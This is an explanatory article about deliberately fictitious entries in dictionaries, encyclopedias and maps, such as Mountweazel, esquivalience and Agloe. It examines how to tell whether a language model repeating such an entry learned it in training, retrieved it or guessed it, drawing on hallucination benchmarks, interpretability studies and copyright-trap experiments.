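# What language models learn from deliberately fictitious entries in reference works

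## Fictitious entries, and the three ways a model can come to repeat one

A fictitious entry is an invented item that the makers of a reference work deliberately include and present as real. Dictionaries have included words that nobody used, encyclopedias have included biographies of people who never lived, and maps have shown streets and towns that do not exist. Such an entry is also called a mountweazel, after a photographer invented by the editors of an American encyclopedia in the 1970s. On maps, a trap street is an invented street or an invented detail of a real one, and a paper town is an invented settlement.

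These entries are newly interesting because large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, which can include reference works, copies of them and writing about them. A chatbot that defines a made-up word as if it were ordinary English may be repeating a dictionary's trap, or it may have arrived at the definition some other way. It is often impossible to tell which from the answer alone.

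### Why editors invent things

Most inventors of fictitious entries wanted to detect copying. It is hard to prove that someone copied facts, because two accurate maps of one county ought to look alike. WRVO's *An Imaginary Town Becomes Real, Then Not. True Story* (2014) gives the copier's defence: both maps describe the same world, so of course they match. A match is evidence of copying only to the extent that it is more likely if the rival copied than if the rival worked alone. A real town would probably appear on the rival's map either way, so the match proves nothing, but a made-up town has almost no chance of appearing unless the rival copied it.

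A fictitious entry can be small. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can you spot a town that isn't?* (1999) lists a road that bends a little differently from the real one, a false street name and a number with no purpose. A 2002 street map of Manchester labels Dickinson Street "Philpott St". In August 2008 the Slovak weather service suspected a commercial website of copying its data, so it changed one mountain's temperature from 9.5 °C to 1 °C, and the website soon showed 1 °C too. Frank Jacobs, who writes the Strange Maps column for Big Think, explains that mapmakers favour dead ends and remote hamlets because rivals are less likely to notice them and drivers to need them.

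Other entries are jokes. Michigan's official state map for 1978 showed two fictitious towns in Ohio, Beatosu and Goblu, named to support the University of Michigan's football team against its rival, Ohio State University. Often an entry has more than one motive. The German medical dictionary *Pschyrembel* included the stone louse, a rock-eating animal borrowed from a comedian, as a trap for copiers. The publisher dropped the entry in 1996 but restored it the next year after readers protested, adding a passage on the animal's role in the fall of the Berlin Wall.

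By then every reader of *Pschyrembel* could know that the louse was a joke. It is an exposed entry, meaning that somebody has publicly identified it as invented, so much of the text about it mentions this. A secret entry is one that nobody has yet identified in public. Nobody knows how many of these exist, because a trap works only while it stays hidden, which gives publishers reason to keep quiet. Their public statements do little to settle the question, as those of Rand McNally, the big American map publisher, show. The Straight Dope's *Do maps have copyright traps to permit detection of unauthorized copies* reported the firm's assurance that it would never set such traps, along with its admission that a small company it had bought once did. A spokesman repeated the denial to The Christian Science Monitor in 1999. But in *Ask a Cartographer*, Tom Vitacco (2024), the firm's own director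 of mapping data, wrote that Rand McNally "stopped the practice in the 1980s", which implies that the firm had once set traps.

### Lillian Virginia Mountweazel

The *New Columbia Encyclopedia* of 1975 has a fictitious entry for Lillian Virginia Mountweazel, 1942–1973, an American fountain designer who turned to photography. According to the entry, her subjects included New York City buses, the cemeteries of Paris and rural American mailboxes, and her mailbox photographs were collected as *Flags Up!* The entry also says that she came from Bangs, Ohio, and died at 31 in an explosion while on assignment for *Combustibles* magazine.

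The lexicographer Susie Dent (2026), in *Ghost towns and ghost words*, calls Mountweazel's invented biography a plagiarism trap. If the photographer had appeared in a rival encyclopedia, Columbia's editors would have known that the rival had copied theirs. One of those editors described planting a fake entry as a tradition among encyclopedias. The editors were plainly enjoying themselves too, since a trap did not require the joke of having a woman from Bangs die in an explosion, and the same volume also includes a blind artist, Robert Dayton, who worked in smells. Mountweazel's name came to stand for fictitious entries in general through an article Henry Alford wrote for *The New Yorker* in August 2005 about a different invented entry.

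### Esquivalience

Alford was looking for the noun *esquivalience*. Christine Lindberg, an editor of the *New Oxford American Dictionary*, had made it up, along with its meaning and history, as the magazine WORLD recounts. Oxford was distributing the dictionary's text electronically, which made it easy to copy, and included the word in the first edition in 2001 to catch anyone who did. *Esquivalence and Other Mountweazels* (2005) quotes the entry, which defines the word as "the willful avoidance of one's official responsibilities", dates it to the late nineteenth century and derives it, with a "perhaps", from the French *esquiver*, to dodge or slink away.

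In 2005 word leaked that the second edition contained a fake beginning with *e*. The linguist Anne Curzan (2014), in *Dictionaries and the idea of “real words”*, describes what Alford did next: sort through the dictionary's 3,128 entries under that letter and consult six lexicographers. According to Quill and Quire's *On the falsification of books* (2005), the search produced a shortlist of six suspicious words, a majority of the experts picked the same one, and the editor-in-chief, Erin McKean, confirmed it. The other five had looked odd enough to make the list, so strangeness is a poor test of invention. (Jacobs had a similar experience in London, where he took Elvis Road for a trap street and then found that it exists, just off Lennon Road.)

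The trap had partly worked. The technology writer John Gruber (2005) noted that *esquivalience* had turned up on Dictionary.com. By October McKean had told another lexicographer, Thomas Paikeday, that she would delete it. Paikeday welcomed this on principle, arguing that a dictionary describes what exists and that an anatomist may not add organs to the body, however plausible. The linguist Laurence Horn (2005), in *Fw: "esquivalience" is out*, replied that mapmakers had long done something similar and that an occasional small island or word "seems harmless enough". Their disagreement is about readers, since an entry that deservedly embarrasses a copier also misleads a student who looks it up in good faith.

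### Agloe, New York

The General Drafting Company drew the road maps that Esso filling stations gave to motorists. Its director, Otto G. Lindberg, and his assistant, Ernest Alpers, added a fictitious hamlet called Agloe to the company's map of New York State, at a junction of dirt roads north of Roscoe in the Catskill Mountains. The name is an anagram of their initials, OGL and EA. Some years later Agloe appeared on a Rand McNally map, and General Drafting thought Rand McNally had copied its work.

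In the most common version of the story, Rand McNally answered that Agloe existed. County records showed an Agloe General Store on the spot. Its owners had seen the name on an Esso map, assumed it was the name of the place, and used it for their business. The trap depended on mapmakers having no honest way to arrive at the name, so the store's existence ruined it.

The evidence for parts of this story is thin. The sources disagree on when the town was invented. Open Culture's *Why Mapmakers Put Fake Towns on Their Maps in the 1920s* (2026) gives the decade in its title, WRVO places the invention in the 1930s, and Watershed Post's *Agloe, the Catskills town that doesn't exist* says 1937. The 1937 date is almost certainly too late, because a local newspaper reported the incorporation of a business called Agloe Lodge Farms on 1 May 1930. That business bought a nearby fishing lodge and renamed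 it Agloe Lodge. Longtime residents say the lodge was all there ever was and that no general store stood at the junction. But Watershed Post printed a picture, taken from a visitor's video, of what it called the former store, and NHPR's *With 'Paper Towns,' Author John Green Reopens Search For Agloe, N.Y* (2015) quotes the novelist John Green as saying the place once had a store and two houses. Green himself had found a field and a barn.

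The evidence for the lawsuit is no stronger. NHPR says that the mapmakers sued, Big Think mentions only a protest of innocence, and WRVO describes a courtroom but only presumes that Rand McNally won. Vitacco's account comes from the accused company, but it is hard to count as independent evidence because it follows WRVO's wording almost phrase for phrase. It also repeatedly misspells the town's name as "Algoe". It seems safe to say that a real business took its name from an invented town, but whether it sold groceries is uncertain.

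In February 2014 the United States Geological Survey added Agloe to the national database of place names as "Agloe (Not Official)". WRVO reported in March that Google had just taken it off its maps, but NHPR reported in July 2015 that it was still on them.

### Near neighbours

An entry is fictitious only if someone working on the reference work made it up, knew it was false, and presented it as true. An entry that doesn't meet all of these conditions may still look identical on the page to one that does.

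Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755 defined *pastern* as the knee of a horse, but the pastern is part of the lower leg. When asked why he had made this mistake, Johnson blamed "pure ignorance". His mistake was an honest one, and so are ghost words. The philologist Walter Skeat introduced that term in 1886 for words that enter dictionaries because somebody misread or misprinted a real one.

A hoax by an outsider fools the people who keep the record. In 1974 Punch Imlach, general manager of the Buffalo Sabres ice hockey team, used a pick in the league's draft of new players on Taro Tsujimoto, a Japanese forward he had invented. He admitted the hoax only months later. Reference works on the Sabres have often listed Tsujimoto since then as a known invention, so the same name has been both a hoax and a fictitious entry.

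Fiction does not deceive readers who can see that it is labelled as fiction. Jorge Luis Borges's short story about an encyclopedia article on an imaginary country, Uqbar, appears in a book of stories. But the label can be lost when another work reuses the material. A scholarly German directory of people from the Byzantine Empire includes entries drawn from a 1953 collection of comic tales set in an invented Balkan land. It is unclear whether Argleton, a nonexistent town in Lancashire that Google Maps once showed, was a trap or a mistake.

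A canary trap is also meant to catch copying, but it identifies which copy was the source. Each suspect receives a slightly different version of a document, and the person hunting the leak waits to see which version gets out. A mapmaker's false town is the same in every copy, so it can only show whether a rival used the map. Tom Clancy coined the term in *Patriot Games* (1987), where a secret report has six wordings of each summary paragraph. Four such paragraphs would allow 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 combinations, enough to make each of the novel's 96 numbered copies unique. If a newspaper quotes two or three paragraphs, the combination points to one reader. British intelligence had long used the method under the name "barium meal test".

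Trap streets and canary traps can both be called planted fictions, invented statements put into a text so that their later appearance elsewhere reveals copying. When a language model repeats a planted fiction, it may reveal that the model was trained on the text.

### How a model comes by its text

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. To write an answer, it picks a likely next fragment, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that start out random and change during training. The training program runs the model on a passage of real text, compares the predicted probabilities with the fragment that came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to make that fragment more probable. It does this over trillions of fragments.

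The measure of error in this process is the loss. For a single fragment it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one, and for a passage of *n* fragments it is the average:

loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*(fragment *i*, given all the fragments before it)

The loss is 0.69 for a fragment to which the model gave a probability of 0.5, and 6.9 for one to which it gave 0.001. In the dictionary's definition, "the willful avoidance of one's official" is followed by "responsibilities". A model that has never seen the entry might give that word a probability of 0.05, much lower than "duties", for a loss of 3.0. A model that has learned the entry might give it 0.9, for a loss of about 0.1. (These numbers are illustrative.) An unusually low loss on a passage therefore suggests that the model has seen the text or learned its content. Copies of the entry can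 make this harder to judge because their wording differs. WORLD gives the definition as avoidance of one's "official duties or responsibilities", and a model trained on both versions would split its probability between "duties" and "responsibilities".

Whatever a trained model retains of a dictionary entry is spread across weights that it also uses for everything else it does, rather than stored in a file it can look up.

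Pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage of training, uses a very large body of web pages, books and other text, where a single dictionary entry is a few dozen words among trillions. Finetuning is later, shorter training on chosen text, such as sample conversations that show how an assistant should respond. Both change the model's weights. Researchers who want to know what a model does with a false statement can write one and finetune the model on it, which lets them control how often the model meets it and in what wording. They then learn how the model handles their own fiction under their own conditions, and only indirectly how it handles a fictitious entry that has been in a dictionary since 2001.

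Retrieval does not change a model's weights, so the model keeps nothing from a retrieved page after the conversation ends. When a user asks a question, software searches the web or a document store and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. The model then uses both to predict an answer. A false page can affect a retrieved answer within hours of going online, but it can affect the weights only if a developer later trains a model on it.

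### Three routes to one sentence

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what *esquivalience* means and it replies, "Esquivalience is the deliberate avoidance of one's duties." The chatbot could have arrived at this answer in three ways.

The model may have learned the fictitious entry in training. The invented word appeared in the training text near words about shirking, perhaps many times, and training adjusted the weights until the invented word made those words probable. The model can then define it when asked, without a search or a document in its context.

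The answer may also come from retrieval. The software searches for the word and finds a page that quotes the dictionary, and the model paraphrases the quotation. The model can do this even if its weights contain no information about *esquivalience*.

The remaining possibility is that the model made up the answer. The question implies that the word has a meaning, and definitions often follow such questions in the training text. The word also contains most of the French verb *esquiver* ("to dodge"), which any model trained on French has encountered, and its ending marks an abstract noun. "Avoidance" is therefore a reasonable guess, but so is something about equivalence, which the word resembles, and the model would give that wrong definition just as fluently. Lindberg designed the word to look as though its form fit its meaning, so a model that guesses has a fair chance of giving the meaning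 she chose.

A model produces the words by the same kind of calculation every time, and the sentence doesn't show how the model came to repeat the entry. General Drafting faced a similar problem when it found Agloe, a town it had invented as a trap, on a competitor's map. The match was real, but the name could have got there in a way that the trap's designers had not foreseen.

Simple measures can remove some of the ambiguity. Switching off the search tool rules out retrieval. To estimate how much a model can guess, a tester can ask about control entries, which are invented items of the same kind that nobody ever published. If the model defines those just as readily, its definition of *esquivalience* is no evidence of memory. Details that the name does not suggest are stronger evidence than the general meaning. A model could guess a French root from the look of *esquivalience*, but it could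 not guess the mailboxes or *Combustibles* magazine from the name "Mountweazel". "Agloe is a hamlet in New York" is very weak evidence if the question already mentioned New York.

Even if we establish that a model learned the word in training, we may not know which text it came from. Since August 2005, journalists, bloggers and linguists have often quoted the definition of *esquivalience*, nearly always to say that it is fake. A model could therefore reproduce the entry perfectly without having been trained on a page of the *New Oxford American Dictionary*. In that case it would probably also have been trained on statements that the word is fake, and we might expect it to mention this. A model that had learned a still-secret entry would have learned it from the reference work or from somebody's copy, with nothing nearby to mark it as false.

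## Is the model remembering an entry or inventing an answer?

Invented entries become famous only after someone exposes them, so the famous ones are poor tests of a language model. Most of a model's training text about *esquivalience* calls it a fake, so a chatbot that answers "that word is invented" is repeating the exposure rather than assessing the word itself. The model is closer to someone who has read Henry Alford's article about the word than to the lexicographers he consulted, who had only their own judgement to go on.

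If the *New Oxford American Dictionary* contained a second invented word that nobody had identified, a model that had learned both words could correctly call *esquivalience* a fake and present the second as ordinary English. Both answers would be accurate recall of the training text, and neither would show whether the model can recognise a fiction that nobody has pointed out.

### Asking a chatbot about *esquivalience*

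The technology columnist Wendy Grossman put the word to ChatGPT in February 2023, when the chatbot could not yet search the web, and described the result in netwars' *Esquivalience*. She asked whether it was a real word. ChatGPT answered that it was made up and not standard English, then credited it to Adam Jacot de Boinod and his book *The Meaning of Tingo*. Grossman searched the text of the book and did not find it. When she suggested Christine Lindberg, the dictionary editor who really did invent the word, ChatGPT first wandered off to the singer-songwriter Christine Lavin and only then agreed on Lindberg. On a later day she asked again and got a new inventor, the comedian Adam Rifkin. (Her note on that second attempt spells the word "esequivalience", so she may not have typed quite the same question.)

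She also tried *wox*, which the humorist Gelett Burgess published in 1914 in a dictionary of openly made-up words. ChatGPT replied that it had certainly come across the word, but it did not name Burgess until Grossman did. It then agreed that he was the inventor and named the right book, but wrongly gave the meaning as making fun of something. The book defines *wox* as "a state of placid enjoyment; sluggish satisfaction". ChatGPT's agreement about Burgess is not evidence that it remembered him, because Grossman had supplied his name. The definition was a better test of memory because she had not supplied it and the word does not suggest it.

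Grossman says the sample is small, and the ChatGPT of early 2023 is several generations old. Nobody appears to have published a larger, systematic test of chatbots on *esquivalience* or Lillian Mountweazel.

Even the correct half of the *esquivalience* answer is ambiguous. ChatGPT may have learned from the coverage that the word was a fake, though it named several wrong inventors, which suggests it had not learned much of the story. But chatbots also give this kind of answer about genuine words that they cannot define. Vitevitch (2025), in *Examining Chat GPT with nonwords and machine psycholinguistic techniques*, drew 52 words from a dictionary of extinct English, two for each letter, and asked ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) to define each one. For 11 of them, all once in use, it replied that standard dictionaries did not seem to recognise the word. A model that had learned nothing about *esquivalience*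 could therefore give a similar reply.

### Recalling rare words

Vitevitch, a psycholinguist at the University of Kansas, also found that ChatGPT correctly defined 36 of the 52 words, or 69%, although English speakers had mostly stopped using them by the late nineteenth century. Hardly anybody uses extinct words or secret fictitious ones, so a model has to learn them largely from reference works and from people who enjoy listing odd words. Vitevitch had left out words whose parts give away the meaning, such as *biblioklept*, a book thief, so guessing is unlikely to have produced most of the correct answers.

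ChatGPT could search the web by June 2024, when Vitevitch ran the test, so some of the definitions may have come from web searches. This part of the study also had no control entries to show how often ChatGPT could produce a correct meaning by chance.

The five wrong answers show how ChatGPT guesses. *Flothery* once meant slovenly but trying to look showy, and ChatGPT defined it as light, airy or fluffy, which is what the word sounds like. It connected *zoldering*, an old insult, with the Dutch word for an attic, and it took *wangary*, a word for soft and flabby meat, to be the South Australian town of that name. If *flothery* had meant "fluffy", the same guess would have counted as correct, and nobody could have told from the answer that it was a guess.

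### Defining words that nobody has published

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests how often models define things that don't exist, using 62,411 invented terms and names. Jung and Gonen made these by cutting up real medical, scientific and legal terms and the names of events, places and creative works, then recombining the pieces. For example, they joined parts of *enteric* and *macromolecule* to make *entermolecule*, then substituted it for "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to get "entermolecule chemistry". The same process produced a "Battle for Wagner" and a "Dock Hill miners' strike".

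A program that shuffles real words will sometimes produce a real phrase, so Jung and Gonen searched for every candidate in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents that researchers use to train language models. They discarded the 31,001 of 109,573 candidates (28%) that occurred at least once. Control entries that researchers make up may not be new either.

They then asked 23 models about the surviving inventions, or about samples of them. Some questions asked whether the thing existed ("Does the term X actually exist?"), while others assumed it did ("What does X mean?"). A response counted as a hallucination if it gave information about the thing as though it were real, and as an abstention if it expressed doubt, asked for context or pointed out a problem with the question. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the responses. On a sample of 120, it agreed with four human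 judges about as well as they agreed with one another.

Across the whole collection, six widely used open models treated an invented concept as real in 16.2% of their answers to the first kind of question and in 33.4% of their answers about meaning. The averages conceal very large differences between models. These are the results for some of the models on a sample of 1,060 invented terms:

| Model | Treated as real when asked if it exists | Treated as real when asked what it means |
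|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B (Alibaba) | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 7.5% | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 6.3% | 41.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 33.3% | 87.3% |

The number before the B is the model's size in billions of weights. The larger Llama invented meanings about twice as often as the smaller one, so greater size doesn't prevent the problem. Newer models aren't reliably better either, since Gemini 3.6 Flash was no more cautious about meanings than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 23 models did not include OpenAI's or Anthropic's flagship models, and most of the made-up terms are technical phrases rather than single words like *esquivalience*, so the exact rates will not apply to every chatbot or every dictionary.

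These rates limit how much evidence a definition provides that a model has learned a secret entry. When asked what a term means, Gemini 3.6 Flash defines about 42% of the terms that nobody has ever published. Even if it always defined the words it had learned, a definition would be only about 2.4 times as likely for a learned word as for an unpublished one (1 ÷ 0.416). For Gemma 3 12B the ratio is about 1.15, so a definition is almost no evidence that the model learned the word. If the tester asks instead whether the word exists, a "yes" from Gemini could be up to 16 times as likely for a learned word (1 ÷ 0.063).

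A model's "yes" to the existence question doesn't show that it has learned the dictionary's definition, or any definition. The model might give the same answer for a name that merely looks familiar.

A model's refusal to answer doesn't show whether it saw the entry in training, either. Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained on concepts the researchers had invented and on real ones, across 64 combinations of model, question and type of concept. Models that abstained often on invented concepts also tended to abstain on rare real ones, defined as those with no more than 15 occurrences in Dolma. That correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.31 for common concepts. A secret entry in one dictionary will usually be rare text, so we should expect a model to hedge about it in much the same way whether or not it was in the training data.

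How readily a model declines to answer also depends on tendencies that have little to do with what it has learned. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested models' knowledge about real entities. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave answers that fitted the entity 38.8% of the time. But Gemma gave false answers to another 58.7% of the questions and Llama to only 30.0%, because Llama declined nearly all the rest. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 Mini each declined about half of the questions. If a publisher asked about a secret entry, Gemma would probably give a definition and Claude might well decline to answer, even if neither model's training had included the dictionary.

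A model can decline to answer and still make something up. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 23 went on to make specific claims about related things. Eleven of those 23 included something false. Grossman had received such an answer from ChatGPT, which correctly declined to treat *esquivalience* as a standard word but then made up its author.

### Does the model register that a name is unfamiliar?

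Researchers who have a model's weights can examine the numbers it computes while it processes a name, before it starts to reply, so they don't have to rely on its answers.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked inside Google's small open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, for signals that distinguish known names from unknown ones. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if a model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many simpler signals. One signal came on almost only for known names and another almost only for unknown ones. The second came on for "Michael Joordan", the film *20 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", all made up.

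Ferrando and colleagues also changed the signals artificially to see whether they affected the answers. When they strengthened the "unknown" signal, Gemma 2 2B declined almost every question, including questions about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" signal made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Signals that lead the model to say it can't answer seem to be on by default in any conversation with a user. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them, but they stay on for an unfamiliar one, Michael Batkin, so the model apologises. When the researchers artificially activated the signals for a known name in a question about Batkin,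 the model named a sport more or less at random. They caution that the interventions had to be strong to have much effect and that the signals they found are probably only part of the mechanism.

The same study offers a plausible explanation of how a model can get a name right and everything else wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. His name was familiar enough to weaken the "can't answer" signals, so the model produced a likely title even though it could not recall one. Something similar may have happened when ChatGPT credited *esquivalience* to Jacot de Boinod, a writer on curious words. This is only a guess, because nobody has examined ChatGPT's internal workings while it answered that question.

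For most commercial models, outsiders can't check whether this sense of familiarity comes from the training text, because the companies don't publish that text. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) instead used the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights and whose entire training text, the Pile, is public. They took simple sentences about real people, companies and products and replaced the names with invented ones of the same type. In a sample of names they checked, the median number of occurrences in the Pile was between 112 and 1,989 for real names, depending on the kind of fact, and between 0 and 2 for invented names.

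They then trained a simple classifier to tell real names from invented ones using only Pythia's internal numbers. Given one name of each kind, the classifier ranked them correctly more than 90% of the time for models with over two billion weights. It did worst on people's names, the category in which the most invented names happened to appear in the Pile. Part of its success may have come from something other than memory, because a language model had made up the invented names, and such names may look alike in ways that a classifier can learn.

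Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested this more carefully. The study compares 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities with 240 fabricated ones, whose names Brzezinka chose so that a model would break them into about as many fragments as the real names. The real entities fall into ten bands of fame, measured by traffic to their Wikipedia pages. In all 12 models, from four families, the internal numbers separated real names from fabricated ones. In models whose developers had trained them heavily on Polish, these numbers also rose with fame, with an average correlation between 0.28 and 0.57. In the other models this correlation was never above 0.11.

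Two of the Polish models were existing models given extra training on Polish text, which allowed a before-and-after comparison. The correlation between the internal signal and fame rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. This is good evidence that the signal reflects how much text about a name a model has trained on.

The signal therefore cannot detect a fiction as such. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemma 2 2B's internal numbers perfectly separated questions about 50 invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, from questions about 50 real ones. But they separated obscure real things from well-known ones almost as well, so they measure familiarity. If a model has trained on many copies of Mountweazel's biography, her name should look familiar to it, as a minor real photographer's would. A real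 but obscure photographer might look as unfamiliar as one the tester had just invented.

Nor does a model necessarily act on the signal. Despite that perfect separation, Gemma 2 2B made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things, while Meta's Llama 3.2 1B declined them all. Pythia nearly always completed a sentence like "Allan Peiper was born in" with a particular place, even after Srinivas and colleagues had swapped in an invented cyclist and a vaguer phrase such as "a region in his country" would have been safe. (Pythia has never had the later training that teaches an assistant to decline.)

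Galeone and colleagues describe the gap geometrically. They treat the model's internal numbers as a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The direction that distinguishes invented from real is about 83 degrees from the direction that produces a refusal, which is nearly a right angle, so the point can move a long way along the first without getting much closer to a refusal. When the researchers pushed the model's numbers in a direction rotated 15 degrees from the first toward the second, refusals of plausible inventions, such as a "Treaty of Valmora", rose from 13% to 60%, and the model mistakenly refused one of 55 real questions. Without this intervention, Gemma had declined 40% of the inventions with obviously made-up names, so it was less likely to refuse plausible ones, which are the kind editors try to write. The models were small and so were the sets of questions, with 30 for each kind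 of invention, so the percentages are rough.

These findings suggest that a publisher with a secret entry could test a model even when it declines to answer. If the model's weights are public, the publisher can compare the internal signal for the secret entry with the signals for control entries. None of these experiments tried this on a fictitious entry from a reference work, and with most commercial chatbots the publisher can see only the answers.

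### Counting matches instead of answers

Asking a model whether it has come across a word may not show whether it remembers the entry. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked models which of two names they recognised better. The answers of models from three different companies agreed closely with one another (a correlation of about 0.90), but less well with what models could state about the names. The answers seem to reflect how famous a name is in general. However, a model almost never preferred an invented name to one that it could demonstrably say something about.

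Li and Shi used a better method in their main experiment. They gave 36 models the names and short descriptions of 4,685 real people, software tools, papers and other things, and invited the models to reply "unknown" if they did not recognise a name. A model got credit only if its answer included at least one specific, correct fact that was not in the description and that nobody could easily guess. A fluent biography of the wrong person got no credit. Li and Shi also tested 45 invented people and things the same way, checking the answers against facts made up for each one. Invented people and artifacts scored 0.02 or less, so at most about one model in fifty got credit for a typical one. Invented research papers scored 0.06, because a model can guess what a paper contains from a descriptive title.

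The same method works for a dictionary. Suppose that a publisher makes up 100 words, writes a definition for each, picks 50 of them at random to print and locks the other 50 in a drawer as control entries. Some years later the publisher asks a model to define all 100, with web search off. The results (which are imaginary) look like this:

| The model's answer | 50 printed words | 50 control entries |
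|---|---|---|
| Confident definition that matches the publisher's | 30 | 1 |
| Confident definition that does not match | 12 | 39 |
| No definition | 8 | 10 |

The model confidently defined 42 of the printed words and 40 of the words in the drawer, which it cannot have learned anywhere. A difference of two words in 50 could easily be luck, so the number of confident definitions is not evidence that the model trained on the dictionary.

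The model, however, gave the publisher's own meaning for 30 printed words and for only one of the controls. Because the publisher chose at random which words to print, the printed ones should have been no easier to guess, and we would expect about one lucky match among them. The model must have got the other 29 or so matching definitions from the dictionary or from text that repeated them. The 12 definitions of printed words that didn't match were probably guesses, and a user who saw all 42 could not have told which were which.

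Counting matches also works on a model that often declines to answer. If a model declined to define 44 of the 50 printed words and all 50 controls, but gave the publisher's meaning for the other six words, those six matches would still need an explanation, even though a publisher who looked only at how rarely the model answered would conclude that it had learned nothing.

### What a fair test of a secret entry needs

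Only someone who knows which entry is invented can run the test, which in practice means the publisher. Running it can also reveal the entry, because a company that runs a chatbot may keep the conversations and train later models on them, and publishing the result exposes the entry to everyone. The controls also become less useful once they are public, since later models may be trained on them. Jung and Gonen plan to release the program that generates their invented concepts, partly so that testers can replace any that have entered training data.

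Most secret entries are already in print, and their publishers did not set aside a random half as controls. They have to write the controls afterwards, and can easily make them unfair. *Esquivalience* suggests its meaning, so its controls should suggest theirs about as strongly. If the controls were opaque strings of letters, the model would correctly guess the meaning of *esquivalience* more often than the meanings of the controls, and the difference would look like memory. The editor needs to write down a definition for each control before seeing any of the model's answers, and the publisher should search for every control to check that it isn't a real word.

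Real but rare words from the same dictionary are a useful second comparison. If the model cannot define those either, we learn very little from its failure on the secret entry, because it may have trained on the dictionary and retained almost none of the obscure entries. If it defines most of the real words correctly, as ChatGPT did with Vitevitch's extinct words, but cannot define the secret entry, there is some reason to think it learned the real words from other books.

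The tester should ask each question in a new conversation, use the same wording for the secret entry and the controls, and reveal no part of the answer. The tester should also ask each question several times, because a detail that changes between attempts is probably a guess. Grossman, for example, got two different inventors on two days. However, a model can also repeat the same wrong guess. Whoever compares the answers with the printed entry should not know which words are controls, and should decide in advance what counts as a match. Otherwise, they might accept "a kind of evasion" as close enough for the secret word but reject an equally vague answer for a control.

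If a publisher has only one secret entry, the usefulness of the test depends on how much unguessable detail that entry contains. Mountweazel's biography has plenty, but a trap street has little more than a name and a position. The tester can ask which streets it joins, but a model that has learned the real streets nearby may guess correctly, and one that has learned the false street may not be able to place it. A match on a trap street is therefore hard to obtain, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the map was missing from the training data.

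## How often a fiction must appear before a model learns it

A dictionary usually prints an invented word once, in a line or two. Training on that entry changes a model's weights very slightly, and training on later text keeps changing the same weights. How much of the entry the model retains depends on how often it appears, in what wording, and how much other text the model trains on.

The number of appearances needed also depends on what counts as learning. Verbatim memorization is the ability to reproduce a particular string of words from training. A tester checks for it by giving the model the start of a passage and seeing whether it produces the rest exactly. Fact learning is the ability to give the content of a statement in words that differ from the training text, so the tester asks a question that the text never posed. A model can do either without the other. It might complete "the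 willful avoidance of one's official" with "responsibilities" but get the meaning wrong when a user asks what *esquivalience* is, or it might explain that the word means shirking one's duties but be unable to quote the dictionary.

A one-line fictitious entry that appears only once is hard for a model to memorize verbatim or to learn as a fact. Verbatim memorization increases with the length of a passage and the number of copies, and fact learning seems to benefit from seeing the same content in many different sentences. Nobody outside an AI company can count how many copies of a fictitious entry from a real reference work its training text contained, so the measurements come from researchers who planted their own fictions a known number of times.

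### Trap sentences in old books

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) took the idea for *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* from maps and dictionaries, and cite Alford's article on *esquivalience*. They added trap passages to the pretraining text of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion weights that a partner team was training on 3 trillion tokens. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model predicts one at a time, and 100 of them make about 75 English words.) They used Llama 2 7B to generate the traps, which were 25, 50 or 100 tokens long and ranged from predictable to very odd prose. They inserted each trap into one out-of-copyright book, at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 random places. CroissantLLM was trained on each book twice, so the most repeated traps each appeared 2,000 times in its training.

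The researchers used 500 traps for each combination of length and number of copies, and held back another 500 passages of the same kind as controls. They tested the finished model by measuring its loss on each passage, not by asking it questions. They then divided that loss by Llama 2's loss on the same passage, because some passages are easy for any model to predict. A low ratio suggests that CroissantLLM had trained on the passage.

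The results are AUC ("area under the curve") scores. The AUC is the probability that the test rates a randomly chosen trap from the training text as more likely to have been in that text than a randomly chosen control. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a test that always rates the trap higher scores 1.

| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
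| 50 tokens | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The test still could not detect a 50-token trap after 100 copies. Only the longest traps with the most copies reached an AUC of 0.75, which means the test ranked a trap and a control in the wrong order a quarter of the time. The dictionary's entry for *esquivalience*, including its date and French root, is about as long as the shorter traps.

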